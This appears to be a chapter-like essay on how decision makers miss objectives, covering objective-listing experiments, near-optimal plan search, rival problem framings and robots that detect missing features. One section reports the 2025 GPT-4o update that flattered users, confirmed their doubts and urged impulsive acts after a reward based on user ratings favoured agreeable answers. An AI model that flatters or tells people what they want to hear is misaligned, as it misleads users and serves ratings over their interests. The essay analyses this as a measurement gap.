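In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report that, of 94 students asked why they had missed objectives for buying a poster, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. They also found signs of both problems in the 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories. In Study 1, people had written an average of 2.6 objectives from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the one they covered worst. If they had forgotten objectives at random, those averages would have been 1.8 and 1.4.

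Examples don't seem to help people think more broadly. In one experiment with 158 MBA students, some saw four sample objectives before writing their own lists. After adjusting for those four, they listed no more objectives than the unaided group. They later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the unaided group. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory tests, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

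When given headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits", people wrote 12.7 objectives instead of 9.2, but still recognised 7.9 missing ones. They had apparently split the same concerns into finer pieces.

Warning people that they had probably missed some objectives worked better. In the last experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, and each then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a statement that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives and can find more if they try.

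| Request | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list, with no warning | 0.55 |
| Warning, add any | 2.77 |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, add any, with four categories | 3.56 |

Without the warning, 80% of people added nothing, while in every group that received it, more than 80% added something. They rated these additions about as highly as their first objectives. But the table only counts the objectives people wrote down, and the experiment with headings showed that a longer list can leave just as many gaps. The ratings make it unlikely that the additions were just padding, but people may still have split earlier objectives into finer ones.

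Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their objectives alone, try to double the number, and only then look at a template or talk to others. People who start with a group discussion may follow the first ideas they hear.

Language models could now provide a template for almost any decision. Bohanec, Rajkovic and Rajkovic tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek and concluded that such tools may help substantially with collecting and organising criteria. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six decisions that experts had already analysed in print. They scored each set from 1 to 7 on nine properties, an expanded version of Keeney and Raiffa's five, and asked experts from the original analyses to check the scores.

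The model's objectives scored well individually, with medians of 5 for being measurable and 6.25 for being understandable. They scored poorly as a set, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. For evacuating large buildings, the model produced 20 objectives but left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. For drug development, it left out the economic cost to society. As at Seagate, some of the missing objectives concerned people outside the organisation.

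Keeney thought the evacuation lists were better than most individuals could write, but unsuitable for a serious analysis because they mixed means with ends. Telling the model to leave out means had little effect.

Simon and Siebert got better results on two of the decisions by giving the model advice on how to find objectives and then an expert's criticism of its first attempt. Both sets shrank to six objectives. For cybersecurity, the completeness score rose from 3 to 4. For drug development, it fell from 5 to 4.5 while conciseness rose from 2 to 5. Removing objectives that are only means to others can shorten a list with little loss of completeness, but these are only two cases, and newer models may behave differently.

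People can also check a model's list against evidence. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that matches criteria to excerpts from customer reviews. A company's head of procurement used it to choose printers for remote workers. GPT-5.2 proposed 15 criteria, which covered 59.1% of the excerpts. The uncovered excerpts included a cluster about clogged printheads. When the head of procurement added printhead reliability as a criterion, the printer in second place moved to first. After 13 rounds of changes, the criteria covered 68.3% of the excerpts.

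In a second case, an expert used the same program to choose Paris hotels for a business trip. Four of the model's criteria, including the distance to meetings and a workspace in the room, matched no reviews. The expert deleted them, and Wu and colleagues describe such criteria as hallucinated. But reviewers can't know how far a hotel is from another traveller's meetings. When no reviews match a criterion, the data can't be used to score it, but the traveller may still care about it.

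### An objective that OpenAI had written down

An axis can be missing from a list for reasons other than forgetting. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company checked before the release. The company tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might do. It also tried the model on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. These results generally looked good. Staff also talked to the model, and some of them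 said that it felt slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the trial with users had no signal that would reveal it. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. The company weighed good scores against a few people's unease and went with the scores, which it later called the wrong decision.

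OpenAI had identified this objective without a master list. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's position was closer to Annapurna's than to that of the MBA students, because it knew about the concern but its release process had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against its other measures.

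Training may have made the gap more harmful. The update added a reward based on users' ratings, and people sometimes rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The case resembles the earlier models, in which pressure to improve a measured axis lowers an omitted one. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

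Time was also missing. A thumbs-up after one answer can't show how a month of flattery affects someone. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that aims such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. In a passage reproduced in a thread on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

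OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, which would fill this gap. It also promised to let staff's impressions block a release even when the measurements look good. The second promise could help with problems nobody has named yet, if the company keeps it.

### Why measuring everything fails

OpenAI could keep adding a test after every surprise, and a cautious manager might try to add them all in advance. Apart from the cost, adding tests makes the map less useful, because fewer and fewer plans dominate one another.

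Suppose there are *n* random plans with scores on *m* independent axes and no ties. Let E(n, m) be the average number of efficient plans. With one axis, only the best plan is efficient, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more axes,

E(n, m) = E(1, m−1)/1 + E(2, m−1)/2 + … + E(n, m−1)/n.

The formula follows from sorting the plans:

1. Put the plans in order on the last axis, from best to worst.
2. Only plans higher in this order can dominate the plan in position *k*, because it beats all the lower ones on the last axis.
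3. The plan in position *k* is therefore efficient exactly when none of the *k* − 1 plans above it dominates it on the other *m* − 1 axes.
4. Among *k* plans, an average of E(k, m−1) are efficient on those axes. Each of the *k* plans is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance for the plan in position *k* is E(k, m−1)/k.
5. Adding up these chances for all *n* positions gives the formula.

With two axes, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 plans. More axes give the following averages:

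| Axes | Efficient plans out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

When *n* is very large, E(n, m) is roughly (ln n)^(m−1) / (m−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 plans and four axes, this approximation gives 55 and the exact sum gives 76, so the exact sum is better for problems of ordinary size.

Scores on real axes often rise and fall together, which keeps the front smaller than in the table. But if quiet plans tend to deliver fewer parcels, adding quiet as an axis can enlarge the front by more than the table suggests.

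A long list makes it less likely that a plan that happens to be excellent on something unmeasured will drop off the front. Such a plan has less than a 1% chance of staying on the front with two independent axes, and about a 77% chance with ten. But few managers can compare 765 plans across ten columns. They will probably concentrate on two or three columns that they understand, and the others will then affect the choice no more than if nobody had measured them.

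## Showing people different plans and different problem statements

A manager who can't compare 765 plans across ten columns could still look closely at three plans that work quite differently. Someone who hadn't thought to list quiet as an objective may do so after noticing that one plan sends the robot out at six in the morning and another at nine.

Planners have two methods for discovering unmeasured dimensions by looking at results. In *modelling to generate alternatives*, analysts keep the measured axes and search for plans that score well on them but differ in design. With *rival framings*, they solve the same problem under several sets of objectives, then score every plan they find on the objectives from all the sets.

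### Why the best plan may lie below the front

Brill (1979) warned in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that models of public decisions leave out important considerations. The best plan may therefore lie in the "inferior region" that a multi-objective analysis rejects, as plan E does for a manager who cares enough about pedestrians and residents. Brill wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and prompt people's own ideas, rather than expect the models to find the answer.

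Planners who look below the front need to search only part of the way down. Suppose the value of a plan is M + H, where M is its measured score and H is the value of everything unmeasured, both in euros per day. Let q be the plan with the highest measured score and p the plan with the highest total value.

1. Since p has the highest total, M(p) + H(p) ≥ M(q) + H(q).
2. Rearranging gives M(q) − M(p) ≤ H(p) − H(q).

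The best plan may score lower than another plan on the measured axes, but never by more than its advantage on the omitted axes is worth. If a parcel is worth 1.60 euros, plan E scores 6.20 euros a day less than plan A, the top scorer. E can be the better plan only if its extra 1.2 metres of clearance and 6 points of quiet are together worth at least 6.20 euros a day. If no difference on the omitted axes could be worth more than 9 euros a day, the best plan must score within 9 euros a day of A.

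The argument assumes that measured and unmeasured value can simply be added together. To use it, people also have to set a limit on how much value there could be in things they haven't identified yet, so it gives only a rough idea of how far to search.

### Searching for plans that differ

The *near-optimal region* contains every plan whose measured scores fall short of the best by no more than a stated tolerance. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) developed a way of exploring it that they called Hop, Skip and Jump. With a single measured score, it works like this:

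1. Find the plan with the best score.
2. Choose a tolerance, and from then on accept only plans that score within it.
3. Among those plans, find the one that makes the least use of features from the plans already found.
4. Add it to the list, and repeat the search until there are enough plans to discuss.

In a model that minimises cost, step 2 adds the constraint cost(x) ≤ (1 + s) × lowest cost, where s is 0.05 for a tolerance of 5%. Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried their method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. It produced plans that performed well on the modelled objectives but had drastically different land-use patterns.

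To run the search for the courier, the software needs each plan's design as well as its scores. Suppose the seven plans have the designs below, and a parcel is worth 1.60 euros.

| Plan | Start | Route | Speed | Score (euros per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6:00 | Pavements | Fast | 180.00 |
| B | 6:00 | Pavements | Medium | 179.00 |
| C | 6:00 | Side streets | Medium | 179.00 |
| D | 6:00 | Pavements | Slow | 178.00 |
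| E | 9:00 | Cycle lanes | Medium | 173.80 |
| F | 6:00 | Cycle lanes | Slow | 172.80 |
| G | 9:00 | Park paths | Slow | 142.00 |

With a tolerance of 5%, a plan must score at least 171 euros, which excludes only G. The search starts from A and picks E next, because E shares none of A's three features. In the next round, C, D and F each reuse two features of A or E, while B reuses three. If the software breaks the tie by score, it picks C.

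The manager can now compare A, E and C, although the software did not account for clearance or quiet. Plan A sends a fast robot along the pavements from six in the morning. Plan E sends a slower one along the cycle lanes from nine and scores 6.20 euros a day less. Anyone who reads the two descriptions together is likely to wonder how the plans would affect people on the pavement.

The result depends on the tolerance. At 3%, a plan must score at least 174.60 euros, so the search excludes E and F and can return only plans from the measured front.

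Brill, Chang and Hopkins set a target for each modelled objective, so nobody has to decide how many euros a parcel is worth. If the depot's targets are at least 85 parcels and at least 30 euros, plans B, C and E qualify. These plans are much like an aspiration set, except that people, rather than an agent, choose among them.

Planners can also use the near-optimal region to test a single claim. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek et al., 2025) recommends this whenever a study calls a technology indispensable because the cheapest plan uses it. The modeller allows a slightly higher cost and searches for the plan that builds the least of that technology. In the courier example, a manager might believe that the robot has to start at six because all four plans on the front do. Searching for the latest start within 5% of the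 best score produces plan E, which shows that the robot can start later.

### How much room a small tolerance leaves

The recommender system example suggests that even a tolerance of a few percent can matter. The system's designers scored only revenue and engagement, and the best point on the measured front left none of the budget for content diversity or community well-being. The next table shows the effect of giving up a small share of the combined score for revenue and engagement and dividing the freed budget equally between the other two attributes.

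| Measured score given up | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 1% | 7.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| 2% | 6.93 | 1.41 | 16.67 |
| 5% | 6.72 | 2.21 | 17.85 |
| 10% | 6.36 | 3.08 | 18.89 |

Giving up 5% of the measured score recovers nearly two thirds of the gap between 14.14 and the best possible total of 20. The last units of revenue and engagement use a lot of the budget, while the first units of diversity and well-being use very little. The numbers depend on the model, but a similar gain is likely wherever returns diminish in this way.

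The near-optimal region also contains bad states, because the freed budget can go unused. With 6.72 each on revenue and engagement and still nothing on the other two, the total is 13.44, worse than the best point on the front.

Models of energy systems have similarly flat optima. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies of European countries, Europe as a whole and the western United States. When costs were allowed to rise by 2%, wind capacity could differ from the cheapest plan's by up to 47% of that plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. Forecasts of technology costs decades ahead are hardly accurate to within 2%, so the cheapest plan in the model may not be the cheapest in reality.

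These ranges are easy to misread because each one assumes that the rest of the system can adjust. A country may be able to do without onshore wind by building offshore wind, or without offshore wind by building onshore wind, but it may not be able to do without both.

Energy modellers usually let costs exceed the minimum by a tolerance of between 2% and 20%. Lombardi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these figures is narrow, coming from the history of the British energy system and from recent pilot studies with stakeholders. The argument about M and H implies that the right tolerance depends on what the omitted axes are worth, which may differ greatly between a wind farm beside a village and one far out at sea.

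Actual energy systems have also developed differently from the cheapest plans. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites work by Trutnevyte that found a substantial difference for Swiss electricity, and Lombardi and colleagues cite similar work on Britain. They attribute the British difference mainly to decision makers who valued particular features of the system more than the extra cost. If that is right, people were choosing plans below the front long before anyone computed alternatives for them.

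### Portugal's energy system in 2050

*The optimal is not always the best* (De Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested how much near-optimal plans differ on axes that a model leaves out. The researchers used a model to find the lowest-cost carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal in 2050, then searched for alternatives that cost at most 10% more.

Their basic search minimised the sum of wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the capacity of technology i at place j. The weight wᵢⱼ grew when earlier plans had relied on that technology in that place, so the search moved towards other technologies and places. This produced 80 plans. The researchers produced another 180 by also pushing one of nine quantities, such as onshore wind or battery storage, as high or as low as possible.

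They then estimated five environmental impacts for each of the 260 plans: climate change, land use, water use, ecotoxicity and use of scarce materials. The search had not included any of these. The impacts ranged from 50% lower to 350% higher than those of the cheapest plan. A planner who looked only at cost would have treated all these plans as nearly equivalent.

The cheapest plan did badly on some omitted axes but well on others. It used more land than three quarters of the alternatives and nearly as much water as the quarter that used the most, and its effect on the climate was about average. But it used less scarce material than three quarters of the alternatives, and its ecotoxicity was also low. This suggests that, unlike in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the omitted axes did not all trade off against the measured one.

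The exact range is uncertain because the impact estimates depend on a database of materials and manufacturing processes, and the researchers did not assess the uncertainty of its individual entries. They also chose the five impacts themselves, so the study shows how much a known omission can matter inside the near-optimal region. It did not test whether people looking at the plans would have discovered the omission.

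### What people do with different plans

In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) conclude from experiments that a person and a model together make better decisions when the person sees a few different plans than when the plans are all alike. *Sensitivity analysis*, in which analysts vary a model's assumptions slightly and solve it again, can easily produce plans that are alike. For the courier, these might be A, B and D, which start at the same time, use the same pavements and differ only in speed.

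An editorial, *Water Resources Management* (2009), also concludes from this research that when objectives are added, people often judge the plans that were optimal for fewer objectives to be inferior, as Brill had predicted in 1979. Lombardi and colleagues say these early experiments involved simple problems, and they call for more and larger trials with the people who make real decisions.

A manager can benefit from seeing different plans without naming the missing axis. They can choose plan E because they like it better, even if they never write down "quiet for residents". But if the depot later changes its plan, the axis will still be missing from the table, and the software may discard the quiet plans again.

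People can also steer the search once they have seen some results. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* that no computer can generate every feasible design, so modellers have to choose which features to vary. In their approach, people's reactions to a first set of designs guide the search for the next. If residents liked the later start in plan E, the software would look for more plans that start at nine.

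*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), from a project at Ruhr University Bochum, combines the search with the decision analysts' approach of listing objectives. It uses an existing model of the campus to generate low-carbon systems for heat, electricity and cooling, and multi-criteria decision analysis to compare them. People can then judge the plans on objectives that the cost model leaves out, but only if somebody has thought of those objectives.

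### Solving the problem under several sets of objectives

When people disagree about what matters, analysts can draw a separate map for each view. For example, the depot, the local council and the residents could each choose two axes for the courier.

| Framing | Axes | Plans on its front |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Parcels, energy saved | A, B, C, D |
| Council | Parcels, clearance | A, C, E, G |
| Residents | Parcels, quiet | A, B, C, E, G |

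The analysts then score all these plans on all four axes. Plan E appears on two of the three fronts, although the depot had crossed it out. The depot learns that three of its own four plans come within half a metre of people. It could have learned this by adding clearance to its table, but the exercise made it look at an axis that somebody else had chosen.

*Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to the Red River, which flows from southern China through Hanoi to the South China Sea. The four largest reservoirs in the Vietnamese part of the basin generate electricity, supply farms and hold back monsoon floods. Keeping the reservoirs full produces more electricity but leaves less room to absorb a flood. If the river at Hanoi rises above 13.4 metres, it overtops the dikes.

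The researchers looked for policies that set each reservoir's daily release according to the date, the inflow and how full all four reservoirs are. They formulated the problem in four ways and computed a separate front for each.

| Formulation | Hydropower and water supply | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst result in 50 simulated periods of 20 years | Highest average damage in any of the 50 periods |
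| Worst 1% | Result in the worst 1 in 100 of 1,000 simulated years | Peak water level and duration of high water, each at its worst 1 in 100 |
| Expected value | Average over 1,000 simulated years | Same peak level, and average duration of high water |
| Expected value and variability | Same averages, plus how much hydropower varies from year to year | Same as for expected value |

The worst-case formulation looks the most cautious. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, especially on floods. The national committee for flood control suggested the damage scale, which rises steeply once the river passes 11.25 metres to discourage any policy that lets the water approach the top of the dikes.

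Quinn and colleagues then scored every policy on the objectives of all four formulations, using 100,000 newly simulated years of river flow. The worst-case objective was supposed to prevent disastrous floods, but several of the worst-case policies failed to protect Hanoi against the 100-year flood, the water level that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The objective had instead favoured hydropower, on which the same policies did well by every formulation's measure.

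This is partly because the damage score was an average over 20 years. A policy that causes 5 units of damage every year has the same average as one that causes nothing for 19 years and 100 units in the twentieth. So averaging with dry years could hide a severe flood, even though the researchers took the worst of the 50 periods.

The worst-case policies also used the reservoirs poorly. A compromise policy from that front kept the water level high in the large Hoa Binh reservoir to generate electricity and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir for flood protection. In a wet year, the large reservoirs filled and had to spill water towards Hanoi while smaller ones still had room. The matching policy from the worst-1% formulation released water earlier and made better use of all four reservoirs.

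Simulating more years made the damage scores much worse and changed the ranking of some policies, which showed that the original trade-offs were unreliable. But the damage score has no physical unit, so nobody could tell from it whether the river had overtopped the dikes. The overtopping appeared only on the peak-level axis, which was part of the other formulations. Quinn and colleagues conclude that the policies would have seemed acceptable to anyone who had only the worst-case scores.

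Policies from the worst-1% formulation kept the 100-year flood below the dikes in both the original and the new simulations. They also did well on the worst-case formulation's damage score, but produced less electricity. The tradeoff between more power and safer dikes was therefore real, but the worst-case front had misrepresented it.

The worst-case formulation for the Red River lacked a separate axis for rare, very high water, so policies at the same point on its map could still differ in how often the capital flooded. A better list of objectives would probably not have helped, because everyone there had listed floods.

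Comparing different problem statements can also reveal trade-offs that someone would miss by studying a single front, however carefully. Quinn and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kasprzyk and colleagues, who planned a water supply under several combinations of objectives, constraints and available decisions. Different formulations led to different families of plans, and some missed entire regions of trade-offs that mattered to the decision.

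*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) applies three formulations of a decision problem to a hypothetical lake. A town profits from activities that pollute the lake with phosphorus, and too much phosphorus can cause a change that is hard to reverse. Maximising a single measure of expected economic benefit hid the trade-off between that benefit and the phosphorus level. The best plan by that measure also performed much worse on all the objectives when the researchers varied assumptions that experts might dispute.

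Their procedure lets people add objectives after seeing the results, then solves the problem again from the start. An objection to a particular plan can therefore become a new axis. If a resident complained about the six o'clock start in plan A, the analysts could measure quiet and rescore every plan, including the ones they had rejected.

### What each method can miss

Plans can differ in design without differing on the axis that matters. Suppose the courier's software describes plans by speed but not by start time or route. Starting from A, the fast plan, it would look for a slow one and find D and F within the 5% tolerance. If it picked D for its higher score, the manager would compare two plans that both pass pedestrians at 30 centimetres. For the third plan, the software would look for medium speed and choose B or C, which both score higher than E, so the manager would never see a plan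 that lets residents sleep.

In the study of Portugal, the more technologies a plan used to generate electricity, the greater its environmental impact tended to be. The correlation ranged from 0.39 for materials to 0.67 for ecotoxicity. The least varied plans relied mostly on wind, which did less damage than the solar panels and batteries in the more varied ones. Varied technologies may make a system more resilient, but a planner who took variety as a sign of a lower environmental impact would have tended to pick the more damaging plans.

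If the design features don't predict how plans score on the omitted axis, finding a plan that scores well on it is a matter of luck. Suppose each plan shown has a one in ten chance of being in the best tenth on that axis. The chance of showing at least one such plan is then 27% with three plans, 65% with ten, and 90% with 22. People can discuss three plans in detail, but probably not 22. De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues could deal with 260 only because a computer scored them on impacts the researchers had already chosen.

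The search can also miss large parts of the region. *ORACLE* (2025) compared existing methods on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that the methods left significant areas unexplored. It proposes approximating the whole near-optimal region first and then drawing plans from it, which takes very little computation. This works for convex models, in which any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. People still have to decide which plans to look at.

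Analysts often shorten the list by grouping similar plans and presenting one example from each group. For a net-zero energy system in the United States, Carnegie Mellon University describes groups that differ drastically but cost nearly the same. It warns that the groups will be biased unless the search has explored the region thoroughly.

Another way to shorten the list is to remove dominated plans, but this risks repeating the original mistake. Van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, criticizes standard methods for returning many redundant plans. The thesis treats each investment as a separate objective and prefers plans that no other plan dominates on all of them. If the depot's energy planners wanted every investment to be as small as possible, this test would reject a plan that builds a little more of everything, even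 though the extra capacity could be a safety margin. The Bochum project likewise excludes a plan if another is equally different and costs less, although the more expensive plan might be better in some way that nobody has measured.

Showing people different plans only helps if they can recognise the differences that matter. Almost anyone would think of noise if a plan had work starting at six in the morning. But few people could look at daily release schedules for four reservoirs and see that one schedule would flood Hanoi about once a century. Quinn and colleagues needed a simulation and a separate axis for peak water levels to discover this. Rival framings are therefore better suited to rare or technical failures, while showing different plans is more promising for effects that people can easily imagine.

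However, rescoring can only reveal what at least one framing includes. The depot, the council and the residents might all forget that the robot blocks shop doorways, and then rescoring would not reveal it. Adding a shopkeeper would help, but someone has to think of inviting one. Each extra framing also costs money and takes time. The four Red River fronts took about 2.1 million hours of computing, including 400,000 for the worst-case front.

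## Detecting a missing axis from what people do

People often react to a problem that nobody has listed. If the robot blocks a shop's door, the shopkeeper may push it aside long before anyone thinks to consult shopkeepers. Software that records these reactions can check whether its axes explain them.

Roboticists call these axes *features*. A feature is a number a robot can calculate from a movement, such as the robot's distance from a laptop. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the robot observes what people do and works out how much weight they give each feature. Most methods assume the list of features is complete, so the robot looks for the right weights without checking whether any set of weights could explain what people do.

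### Choices that no weights explain

To run that check, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one treats people as *noisily rational*, meaning that they tend to pick plans with high scores but sometimes don't. If S(p) is the score of plan p, the chance that a person picks it is

P(p) = e^(β·S(p)) / Σ e^(β·S(q)),

where the sum runs over every available plan q. The number β says how closely the choices follow the scores. If β is 0, every plan is equally likely, and as β grows, the person picks the best plan almost every time.

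Suppose the courier's manager has watched all seven plans in operation, but the software knows only about parcels and energy. With a parcel worth 1.60 euros, the model gives these chances:

| β | Manager picks A | Manager picks E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 53.4% | 0.1% |

A high β explains the choice well if the manager picks A, but if the manager picks E, the best explanation is a β close to zero, as if the choice were nearly random. Changing the price doesn't help, because plans B and C beat E by at least 2 euros at any positive price, so with a β of 1 the chance of E always stays below 7%. Either the manager chose carelessly or something outside the table matters. If the manager picks E five weeks in a row, carelessness is hard to believe, since random picks would produce that result only about once in 17,000 tries.

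*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. They extended the work in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). In one example from that paper, a robot carries a coffee mug, and its model includes the mug's height above the table but not its tilt. When a person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, the height changes a little too. A robot that treats every correction as reliable infers that the person cares about height, and its movements start to swing up and down.

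To avoid this mistake, the robot compares the actual push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. People seldom push harder than they need to, so wasted effort suggests that they wanted something else. The 2018 estimate is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest one and k is the number of independent directions in which a person can push. Suppose there are two directions, down and sideways, and the robot knows only about height. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways has a squared size of 9.25, and pushing straight down would have needed 9, so β̂ is 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25, so β̂ is about 0.06. The robot learns about height from the efficient push and almost nothing from the other.

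Bobu and colleagues calibrated the estimate of β with pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew. They then had 12 participants correct a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list of features lacked the one that needed correcting. Each participant worked with a robot that treated every correction as reliable and with one that estimated β.

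The robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the intended movement when the feature was missing, and the two robots did about equally well when it was on the list. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but no significant improvement in how well it understood or completed the task. This is unsurprising, since a robot with no feature for tilt can't learn to keep a mug upright. The method detects that a feature is missing but doesn't identify which one. The researchers had shown participants the movement they wanted, so the study doesn't test whether people would notice the problem themselves.

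### Corrections that the wrong axis explains

In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's listed features were the efficiency of the movement, the height above the table and the distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, no weights fitted well, because distance from the body was not a listed feature. An omitted feature can still escape detection if a listed one happens to vary with it.

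The researchers then repeated the second task with the person in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded from these paths, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop.

The opposite error also occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so a single demonstration fitted poorly even though the feature was on the list. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved the problem here, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They also expect detection to get harder as robots use richer models, because some set of weights will then explain almost any single correction. Detecting a missing feature would require many varied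 corrections that no single set of weights could explain.

The software can also miss an axis when the manager chooses between plans with the same measured scores. Suppose the manager always picks C over B because C leaves pedestrians an extra half metre. The software gives the two plans equal chances whatever β is, so this habit never lowers its estimate of β. Someone would have to check separately whether the manager keeps breaking ties the same way.

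A poor fit can also come from a feature that the robot has but learned badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while the laptop was always in one place. When someone moves the laptop, the robot's arm passes over it and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot treats every such correction as a sign of a missing feature, it keeps adding features and becomes more likely to learn false connections.

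Their robot therefore shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to the laptop's old position and checks whether an existing feature would have explained the push there. In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, both features were zero along the paths near the laptop's new position. After the shift, the correction lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the robot concluded that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.

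If none of the features that the push shifted explains it, the robot prompts the person to demonstrate a new feature, which a neural network can learn from the demonstrations. This adds an axis that no programmer wrote down, but the person has to know what to demonstrate. The diagnosis also assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and Lourenço and colleagues tested it only on a simulated arm.

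### Indifference and inattention

People who teach a robot can neglect things they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from this whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was too busy to show that it does.

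Merker and colleagues express the problem by giving each feature its own β. The chance of a path τ is proportional to

e^(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where φᵢ(τ) is the path's value on feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. If the person doesn't care about the laptop, θ is zero. If the person cares but isn't paying attention, β is zero. The formula contains only their product, which is zero in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate indifference from inattention.

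Their method finds the features in doubt and asks about them:

1. The robot collects some demonstrations and calculates how much each feature varies between them. A feature that the person controls carefully varies little.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it. This step is necessary because a large variation for one feature may be normal for another.
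3. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and selects the most probable set.
4. It names those features in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.
5. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations. For the features it asked about, it relies mainly on the new ones, and for the rest it relies mainly on the originals.

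Suppose a person steers the courier by remote control on ten trips. The speed is nearly constant, but the clearance ranges from 0.4 to 2 metres. In simulations, such a wide range of clearances is six times as likely if the driver neglects clearance, and such a steady speed is nine times as likely if the driver attends to speed. If every combination was equally likely beforehand, and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the probabilities become:

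| What the driver neglected | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clearance only | 77% |
| Neither | 13% |
| Clearance and speed | 9% |
| Speed only | 1% |

The robot would ask about clearance, but only because clearance was already among its features. This method can therefore choose between candidate axes but can't discover a new one. On a street with hardly any pedestrians, clearance might also vary little because there was seldom anyone to avoid, and the robot could mistake that for careful driving.

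Each extra feature doubles the number of possible sets, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. Merker and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This spares people pointless questions, but it could remove a feature that matters to someone for an unusual reason. If the fork on the table were an heirloom, its owner might never be asked about it.

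### What happened when the robot asked

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four relevant features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more about the features the robot requested. The robot learned better rewards when it chose features by their variation than when it chose them at random, whichever one or two features the teacher had ignored, though the size of the gain varied among pairs.

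Ignoring a feature did not always do much harm. Demonstrations made without regard to height above the table happened to keep the cup low, so the robot did well on height before it asked anything.

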